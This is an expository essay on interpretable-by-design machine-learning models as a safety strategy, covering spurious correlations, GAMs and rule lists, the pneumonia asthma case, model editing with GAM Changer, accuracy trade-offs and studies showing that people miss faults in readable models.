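# Interpretable-by-design models as a safety strategy

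## Spurious elements and models that people can read

A machine-learning model is interpretable by design when people can read how it makes its predictions, as they can with a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. Most modern models are not readable in this way. A neural network spreads its calculation over millions of numbers, so anyone who wants to know why it gave an answer has to fit an explanation to it afterwards. Researchers who favour readable models for safety argue that a reader can find accidental patterns that a model learned from its training data and remove them before the model is used.

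### How accidents get in

Training starts from examples, which are inputs with the right answers attached. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, sets out the standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take m examples with inputs x₁ to xₘ and answers y₁ to yₘ. Choose a loss function L, which measures how far a prediction falls from the answer. Then search for the model h with the smallest average loss:

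(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Nothing in this formula concerns why a prediction comes out right. Any pattern that lowers the average will do.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them perfectly using any of at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

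Developers usually test a model on data held back from training but drawn from the same distribution, meaning the same source sampled in the same way (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*). This test catches a model that has memorised its examples, but it cannot catch the position rule, because stars sit in the same corners in both sets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that the high scores therefore persist through model selection and evaluation. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for a class of regression models that relying on such a pattern can even improve performance on data from the original source.

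Relying on spurious elements can cause errors under distribution shift, when the data a model meets in use differs from the data it learned from. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to measure this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in training appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary image network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on test images weighted to match the training mixture. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified worst, was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

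The 56 images make up 1.2% of the set, so a model could fail on every bird like them and lose only about one point of average accuracy, which people might not notice. After a single pass through the training data, the same kind of network had an average accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% on its worst group.

As a remedy, Sagawa's team also trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and reached 86.0% on that group. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 85.6% for a newer method on the same bird images. *HSFM* (2026) argues that repair is possible because the fault often lies in the final decision rule, while the features beneath it still carry useful information about the bird. But training on the worst group requires labelling each training image by group, so somebody must already have noticed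 the problem with the backgrounds. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods and found this dependence on group labels a serious obstacle in practice. Much of the appeal of readable models is the hope that a person who looks inside one might catch a spurious correlation that nobody had thought to label.

### What counts as spurious

A spurious element is a part of a learned model that reflects an accident of the training data and will mislead the model when conditions change. This is a working definition; *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of the features behind such elements. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace them mostly to how people select data: too few examples, over-represented groups, and random variation in the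 sample.

Noise can look like a spurious element but calls for different treatment. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which the phase of the moon correlated with air quality in one sample of data but not in a new one. Fresh data from the same source will usually expose noise, but where the training data are thin the test data are thin too, so a fluke about a rare kind of case can go undetected. A spurious element still holds in fresh data from the same source, because the accident behind it is a regular feature of that source.

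Some predictors are reliable even though they do not cause what they predict. The brightness of the night sky predicts the tide because the moon drives both. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, since lighting up the sky would not move the sea. But a model that used it would keep working as long as the moon drives both, so relying on it is not a safety problem.

Finally, an effect can be real and stable but unwanted. Online abuse disproportionately targets minorities, so the mention of a minority group predicts that a post is abusive. A filter that uses this pattern will also penalize people who innocently mention their own group. Collecting more data of the same kind will not remove the pattern, so somebody has to decide that the model may not use it, even where it improves average performance.

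Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that 44% of them objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise, while 4% appealed to causation. They complain that papers that discuss generalising rarely specify the conditions they mean. The same complaint applies to the definition above. A model that relies on the background does no harm if it is only used to sort more photographs from the same album. Whether an element is spurious depends on where the model will be used next, so readers need some knowledge of the world as well as of the model.

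### Models that people can read

Researchers have no agreed account of what makes a model interpretable. There is broad agreement, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), that rules, scores, regressions and decision trees qualify as long as they stay small. Developers keep them small by changing what training minimises. In the version that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives, the quantity to minimise is

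(fraction of training examples misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

A **decision tree** applies a series of tests to the input. The result of each test determines the next, until the path ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. Rudin prints a complete model in the one-sided form that researchers call a rule list. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. The model checks three conditions in order and predicts arrest at the first one that holds: the person is 18 to 20 and male, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. If none holds, it predicts no arrest. Anyone who objects to a rule can point to it.

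A **scoring system** adds up points. Rudin's example uses five items to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, for instance, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%.

Those percentages climb unevenly, by 15 points, then 23, then 23 again, then 15, then 7. They climb evenly on another scale, and most additive models work on it. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0; a risk of 73.1% means odds of about 2.72 and log-odds of 1. On this scale each point on Rudin's card adds exactly one, and the log-odds are simply the score minus 1. To get back to a probability, apply the logistic function:

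p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A **generalized additive model (GAM)** keeps the sum and replaces the points with curves. Each feature has its own curve, its shape function, which shows how far each value of that feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes GAMs as linear models with a non-linear function for each feature. With two features:

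log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)

Take a GAM for the risk of a complication after surgery, with numbers made up for the purpose. The baseline b is −2.0, and the shape functions are these:

| Feature | Value | Adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50 | −0.6 |
| Age | 50 to 64 | 0.0 |
| Age | 65 to 85 | +0.8 |
| Age | 86 and over | −0.4 |
| Resting heart rate | under 90 | −0.2 |
| Resting heart rate | 90 and over | +0.5 |

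For a 70-year-old patient with a heart rate of 95, the sum is −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.7. The logistic function converts this to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. For an 88-year-old patient with the same heart rate, the sum is −1.9 and the risk is 13%.

Why would a very old patient be safer? Suppose that the hospital behind the data operated on people over 85 only when they were unusually fit. The drop at 86 is then true of that hospital, and a test on more of its patients will confirm it. At a hospital that operates on everybody, the model will tell surgeons that their frailest patients are in little danger. This is a spurious element, and here it occupies one line of a table. A doctor who finds it odd can overwrite −0.4 with +0.8, and the patient of 88 moves to 33%. (A real model of pneumonia patients had a fault of this kind, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.)

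The table is also a small **explainable boosting machine (EBM)**, a GAM whose shape functions are step functions. An EBM learns these functions by boosting. The training program repeatedly cycles through the features, fitting a very small tree to one feature at a time and adding a fraction of the tree's output to the running total. Each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single step function that a person can plot. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, but the reader then has to interpret a surface instead of a curve.

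Models can be readable without losing much accuracy on tabular data, where each column has a meaning. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that GAMs are still competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when datasets are small. Photographs are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so readable image models keep a neural network and constrain how it reaches its answer.

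A **prototype network** makes predictions based on how closely part of a new image resembles part of a training image. It might classify a bird as a waterbird because a patch of the photograph resembles a stored patch showing a webbed foot. If the stored patch showed waves instead, a reader could see that too. A **concept bottleneck model** first scores concepts that people can name or display, such as 0.9 for "webbed feet" and 0.1 for "perching claws", and then predicts from those scores alone. This approach depends on each score carrying only information about its labelled concept. When a score carries other information as well, researchers call it concept leakage.

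In both designs, a large network still computes the resemblances or scores, and nobody can read that part. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones. They prefer fully interpretable models for most tabular problems and recommend networks with readable intermediate steps for images.

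### Reading a model and explaining one

In the surgery example, the +0.5 for a fast heart rate is a term in the sum that produces the prediction, so someone who reads it is reading part of the model itself. A post hoc explanation is a separate account of an opaque model, produced after training. It may be a simpler model fitted to imitate the opaque one, a map of the pixels that mattered, or a division of the credit for a prediction among the input features, as in the widely used method SHAP.

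Rudin argues that an explanation that imitates an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could use the explanation instead. An imitation can also make the same predictions as the original but compute them differently. Her example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions but mislead a defendant about how the model made them.

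How far this counts against post hoc methods depends on the method. SHAP values are exactly defined and can be calculated exactly for decision-tree models, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes, but they summarise a model's behaviour without reproducing its rules. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) adds that post hoc explanations in general may hold only near one case. They could therefore miss a spurious element that affects other kinds of patient.

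Researchers disagree about how to deal with spurious elements. Varshney argues that people can find and exclude the parts of a readable model that capture quirks of the data, which makes the model safer by design. Critics reply that people often miss faults even in models they can read. Others, including Delzer and Bender, work on explaining opaque models after training and correcting the problems that the explanations reveal. Still others would rely less on human inspection, and would calculate where a model departs from one already regarded as safe or have a language model do the inspection.

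## The case for readable models as inherently safe design

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, began with a definition of safety that engineers apply to things as different as toys and power plants. Under this definition, making something safe means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough to pass some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when people know how likely each outcome is. Epistemic uncertainty is present when people don't know these likelihoods but could in principle find them out. A hospital that has given a drug to 10,000 adults and seen 20 bad reactions can work out the drug's risk. If it then gives the drug to children for the first time, it also faces epistemic uncertainty.

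Training a model to minimise its average loss reduces risk but does nothing about uncertainty. The data may shift after training in ways nobody can know in advance. Even without a shift, the training data may contain no examples of some rare kind of case, so the model's predictions for such cases depend on the learning method's assumptions. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) give the example of an IBM employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, when the data included nobody similar. Finally, a low average loss describes performance over many predictions, but a diagnostic model at a small clinic may only ever be used on a handful of patients.

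Varshney's argument is about uses of machine learning such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where a mistake can ruin someone's life and the training data may not represent the people the model is used on. He does not think that every use needs special safety measures. A web portal that picks the wrong news story hurts nobody, and its operators can measure its average performance over billions of clicks.

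### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers have four general strategies, and Varshney finds a counterpart in machine learning for each.

| Strategy | In engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use models that people can read, and leave out features that do not cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Build a structure to bear more than its expected load | Train for the worst plausible conditions |
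| Safe fail | Fit a fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | Let the model decline to answer and pass the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Carry out audits, train staff, post warnings | Publish code and data so that outsiders can check them |

Safety reserves have a precise form. Write θ for the unknown conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and R\*(θ) for the lowest loss that any model could reach if its developer knew them. The developer then picks the h that minimises

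max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

This closely resembles training on the worst group of bird photographs and has the same weakness, because someone has to list the conditions that θ can stand for.

Safe fail can also miss cases unlike anything in the training data. Models usually decline to answer when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, but an unfamiliar case can lie far from that boundary, and the model will then appear confident for no good reason. Varshney recommends sending every rare combination of features to a person.

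Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen needs no equipment to keep hydrogen from igniting. Varshney proposes two ways to do this in machine learning. Developers can insist on readable models, so that people can spot and exclude the parts that capture quirks of the data. Developers can also leave out features that do not cause the outcome. Ordinary training doesn't require either, so developers have to add both as constraints.

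Readable models fit the airship comparison only loosely. Engineers know before they build an airship that hydrogen is the hazard, and an airship filled with helium stays free of hydrogen without further inspection. A readable model may still contain spurious elements after training, and it becomes safer only once somebody has found and removed them. Until then, it is as hazardous as an opaque model with the same faults. Leaving out non-causal features fits the analogy better, because those features never enter the model. But developers would need to know in advance which features are causal, and they would have to discard reliable predictors such as the brightness of the night sky, which predicts the tide.

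Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count interpreting and repairing an opaque model as inherently safe design, because the interpretation is not the rule that makes the predictions. Rudin argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, that the user cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, and that someone looking for a fault has to check two models instead of one. An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin prints two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

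Rudin accepts that explanations can expose a fault. One network that read chest X-rays had come to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks either a readable model or an explained one would have revealed this. Her objection is that people cannot know when an explanation is right.

### The premises of the argument

None of these researchers sets the argument out formally, but it needs six premises:

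1. Training for low average error can put spurious elements into a model, and tests on data from the same source do not reveal them.
2. In a readable model, a spurious element shows up in a component that a person can examine, and that component takes part in making the predictions.
3. People who know the subject will recognise a spurious component when they see it.
4. Deleting or correcting the component removes its influence on the predictions.
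5. An explanation fitted to an opaque model cannot give the same assurance, because it may differ from the model at the very point where the fault lies.
6. A readable model can be accurate enough that the harm it avoids outweighs any accuracy it gives up.

If all six hold, then wherever mistakes can seriously hurt people, developers should build readable models and have experts inspect them before use.

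The bird photographs support the first premise. The third premise does not have to hold in every case. Varshney defines safety as a matter of degree, so an inspector who finds half of the spurious elements has still made the model safer, provided that the inspection does not lead people to trust the other half. The fourth premise can fail because other features can carry the same information as a deleted one. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this problem in a model for approving loans to poor rural households in India. Applicants' surnames indicated their religion and caste, and dropping the surname did not guarantee fair decisions because other features could correlate with it.

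People have drawn stronger and weaker conclusions from this argument. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that had been trained on data from a million patients and performed excellently in tests, and asked whether a hospital could safely use it. He said it could not until a human expert was able to understand and edit the model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes a more modest case. It describes a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs, and explains that engineers have to rely on testing because they cannot formally verify large neural networks. It predicts that interpretability will matter more in checking such systems, alongside uncertainty estimates and monitoring during use, but it does not require the model itself to be readable.

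### The asthma rule

The best-known example supporting this argument comes from a mid-1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which saves money and spares low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the team decided they were too risky to use on real patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

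The team had also tried a method that learns readable rules. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Any doctor would find this absurd, but the pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

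The model therefore learned how asthma patients fare when they receive intensive care, while the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it. If doctors had followed the predictions, they would have been more likely to send asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

Caruana's team infers that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. The 1990s researchers could have dealt with asthma in a network by retraining it without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling the asthma patients as deaths. They rejected the networks because they did not know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive care, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features.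 It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained a GAM on 9,847 of the patients. The model had a shape function for each of 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph showing lower risk for patients with asthma. The researchers point out that a doctor could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

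Deleting a graph from the model is simple because each shape function is shifted to average zero over the training patients, and a single baseline number holds the overall death rate. Removing any one graph therefore leaves the average prediction unchanged. If every graph were removed, the model would give each patient the same risk, the overall rate of 10.86%.

The graphs also revealed patterns that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that, as with asthma, these patients received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend further investigation before anyone edits these terms. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because of how hospital staff recorded the data. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff either hadn't measured it or had assumed it was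 normal, and there were no recorded rates between 40 and 120.

This case supports the second premise well. The shape functions showed the asthma effect and several other peculiarities, each in a part of the model that a person could change. The case supports the third premise less well, because doctors recognise the asthma rule as wrong only by comparing it with something they already know, and few spurious effects are so obvious. The 1990s researchers also had readable models, yet they did not recognise the problems with lung disease and chest pain.

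Varshney and Alemzadeh report a similar discovery at IBM, where researchers were predicting which employees would resign within six months. Some of the most useful features concerned employees who had joined when IBM bought their company and whose contracts committed them to stay for a fixed period. Those features predicted resignations in the historical data but would not continue to. The researchers found the problem because they had insisted on readable rules. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not report how the model performed in later use.

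### Editing the pneumonia model

Doctors who found a fault in a GAM used to depend on a programmer to fix it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit shape functions on screen. Users can select part of a curve and drag, flatten or delete it, draw a straight line across it, or force it to rise steadily. After each change, the program recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patient the change affects. It also keeps a history so that users can undo their edits.

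The team tried the program on a GAM for the same 14,199 pneumonia patients. A machine-learning researcher shared a screen with a physician and two other researchers, and made the edits after discussing them with the group.

They started with age. The curve dropped sharply after 100, so that the oldest patients had about the same predicted risk as patients 30 years younger. Very few patients were that old, and the drop might have come from a few unusual cases. It might also have been real, if people who live that long tend to be hardy. The physicians were unwilling to deny care to very old patients on so little evidence, so the group raised these patients' predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

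Of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, 28 were in the affected age range. The edit caused the model to misclassify two more of them, both survivors it now predicted would die, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, as one would expect at that age.

The predicted chance of death also jumped by 4.89% between 86 and 87. The group worried that patients just below the jump might miss out on care, so they replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.

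For asthma, they chose the most cautious repair and deleted the effect. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the program, reports that this moved the effect from −0.2 to 0 on the log-odds scale. For a patient who is average in every other way, that raises the predicted risk of death from about 9% to about 11%, so the edit would matter mostly for patients close to the threshold for admission. It also leaves asthma patients with an average predicted risk, although doctors would expect their risk to be higher without treatment. That untreated risk cannot be estimated from the data, because the asthma patients in it usually did get treatment.

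A physician on the team used the program directly to edit another model, which predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital. Predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician flattened the dip, suspecting that doctors had delayed sepsis treatment for these children to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician also raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressures, even though most such readings are probably errors. This will cause more false alarms, which the physician preferred to missing a child with sepsis. Wang's team notes that they might have made the opposite choice in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

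So an edit can reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse, as well as factual knowledge. These judgements differed among seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debt may have no experience of borrowing. Two of those five still raised the curve, one of them because they thought people should not be penalised for having no debt. Another would not change it without consulting finance experts. One participant worried that anyone building the model could add any relationship they liked.

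Measuring accuracy on the existing data cannot settle these disagreements. The accidental pattern is part of that data, so removing it from the model will usually lower measured accuracy slightly, as it did with the patients over 100. Wang's team says that an edited model must be shown to work in its intended use. In 2022 they were planning to introduce the sepsis model at a large hospital and monitor its performance over time. Neither their paper nor Caruana's shows that an edited model saved anyone from harm.

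### The cost in accuracy

The most common objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. If a readable model misses more dying patients than an opaque one, removing the readable model's spurious elements may not make up for the difference. Varshney accepts that accuracy may fall but thinks the gain in safety can be worth it. Rudin argues that for tabular data with meaningful columns, there is usually no significant loss of accuracy.

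The results from Caruana's team support her. They compared models by AUC, which for the pneumonia data is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The second column below is for a larger task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

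| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs of features | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pairs came first on one task and finished 0.0002 behind the best model on the other. The comparison leaves out the neural network from the 1990s, but Caruana's team puts its score about 0.02 above logistic regression's on the same pneumonia patients, roughly level with the GAM's. Wang's team later obtained 0.853 with a GAM on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.850 for XGBoost (a widely used program for boosting trees) and 0.845 for a random forest. According to the 2021 paper, both opaque models had also learned the drop in risk after age 100, but it was harder to see in them.

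Rudin reports that readable models performed about as well as other models in two of her own projects. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that people could read, and it won a prize. She reports that readable models and explained opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. She argues that readability can raise accuracy in practice, because reading the grid models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

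Another of Rudin's examples, COMPAS, provides little evidence about what opaque machine learning can add. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as the three-condition rule list that Rudin prints. The long questionnaire also creates a safety risk, because if clerks enter 1% of the answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if the company published it, so the example compares a short public model with a longer secret one.

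Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate readable models. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is within a small margin of the best. Because any dataset is finite, many models that make different predictions often fit it about equally well, which makes the set large. A large and varied set probably contains some models that a simpler function can approximate closely, and those simpler functions will be nearly as accurate. One sign of a large Rashomon set is that very different learning methods reach similar scores on the same data, as they do in the table above. The argument makes accurate readable models likely but does not guarantee them. Finding the best small rule list or scorecard is also computationally hard, and Rudin concedes that it takes more computing time and expert knowledge than training an opaque model.

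This evidence has limits even for tabular data. On a second pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so some readable models do perform much worse. Caruana's team gives no figure for a GAM on that dataset. The model that nearly tied for first place in predicting hospital readmission also has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and his colleagues admit that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model of that size. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, and show the top six for each of three patients. This lets a doctor follow most of what drives one prediction. But someone searching the whole model for spurious terms would have to check thousands of graphs, and a term that affects only a rare kind of patient could be far down the list.

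None of these comparisons covers photographs, sound or text. Rudin reports that prototype networks classify images about as accurately as the opaque networks they derive from, but the prototype networks are only partially interpretable.

The comparisons also probably overstate how much worse readable models perform. Researchers test the models on data from the same source as the training data, where spurious patterns improve accuracy. If an opaque model leads by half a point, part of that lead may come from patterns like the asthma rule, and that part would disappear at a hospital that treats its patients differently. Measuring it requires data from such a hospital.

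Rudin wants the burden of proof to fall on those who sell opaque models. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

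## The case that people miss faults in models they can read

A ban on opaque models would protect people only if somebody reads the readable ones and notices their faults. The pneumonia team noticed the asthma effect, but one success doesn't show how often inspectors fail. When researchers tested larger numbers of people on whether they notice faults, many of the results were discouraging.

### Pricing apartments

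Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, reported four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before each one, which makes it harder to pick out flattering comparisons afterwards. Participants had to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a linear model to help them. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight features. Half of each group could see how the model worked. For the small model, that meant seeing this formula:

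price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other half saw only the prediction. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which the two models' predictions matched to the nearest $100,000. Everybody therefore saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation differed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model at all. They practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average errors and distances for the ten ordinary apartments:

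| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, workings visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, workings visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
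| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who could see the small model's formula were easily the best at guessing its predictions. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of a large model whose workings were hidden, and their own estimates were no more accurate. They would have done better by copying the small model's predictions, which were more accurate than the average participant's.

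The last two apartments tested whether participants would notice the model's mistakes. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1.516 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The published analysis of variance implies that their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's price on average. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much participants differ), but it is in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

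The other trap was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 but was priced at $1.19 million by the small model. Seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's, though people who saw them ended up further from the true price. People with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people with one.

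The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The pattern was the same with 750 new participants, and the gap on the three-bathroom apartment grew to about a third of a standard deviation. In the third experiment, where 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model and then revised their estimates, seeing the model's workings did no harm.

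Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload, because people busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the small model had just written down a guess close to its inflated prediction, while in the third they had their own earlier estimate in front of them.

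To test the first reason, the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people and dropped the guessing step. Half the participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected less than people who didn't, by more than a third of a standard deviation. With the message, the gap vanished for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap shrank to about a sixth of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance.

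This result may have limited relevance to safety, because the participants were estimating an apartment's price, not inspecting the model. Nobody asked them whether $350,000 was too much for a bathroom, and they could not have changed that figure. Varshney's argument concerns experts who search the whole model before anyone uses it, and the researchers' own work supports him. They designed the three-bathroom apartments by reading the coefficients, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They add that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

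The experiments are stronger evidence against a different safeguard, which is showing a doctor or loan officer the model's workings and relying on that person to catch its mistakes case by case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding the workings until somebody asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. A hospital could do all of this and also have experts inspect the model beforehand.

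But the inspectors may be overloaded too. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including those who saw none. Medical experts presumably bring more patience and knowledge to the task than people paid $2.50 to price apartments, but Caruana's model of hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms, about 500 times as many.

### Trusting the chart

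In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested people much better qualified to find faults. They gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM with its shape functions plotted, and the other five used SHAP to examine an opaque boosted-tree model. Caruana, who had built the pneumonia GAM, was on the research team.

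The team had first interviewed six other data scientists about problems they meet at work, then built those problems into the exercise. For example, data scientists often fill in missing values with the average. To imitate a bad case of this, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model then learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be high earners. This pattern is spurious because it comes from the replaced ages, and it will mislead the model about real 38-year-olds.

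| Problem | How the team built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Overwrote the ages of some high earners with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees into three groups with different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four uneven bands | 3 of 11 |
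| Change over time | Asked whether a model from 1994 would work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | Asked for improvements based on only 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The average participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. This count is lenient, because the team asked a question about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. It also includes two problems that people could spot without finding anything odd in the model. Participants had 44 chances between them to notice the four faults that the team had written into the data, and they did so 11 times.

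The participants were confident. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average, and the reasonableness of what the charts showed at 5.0. One participant said of the GAM's spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

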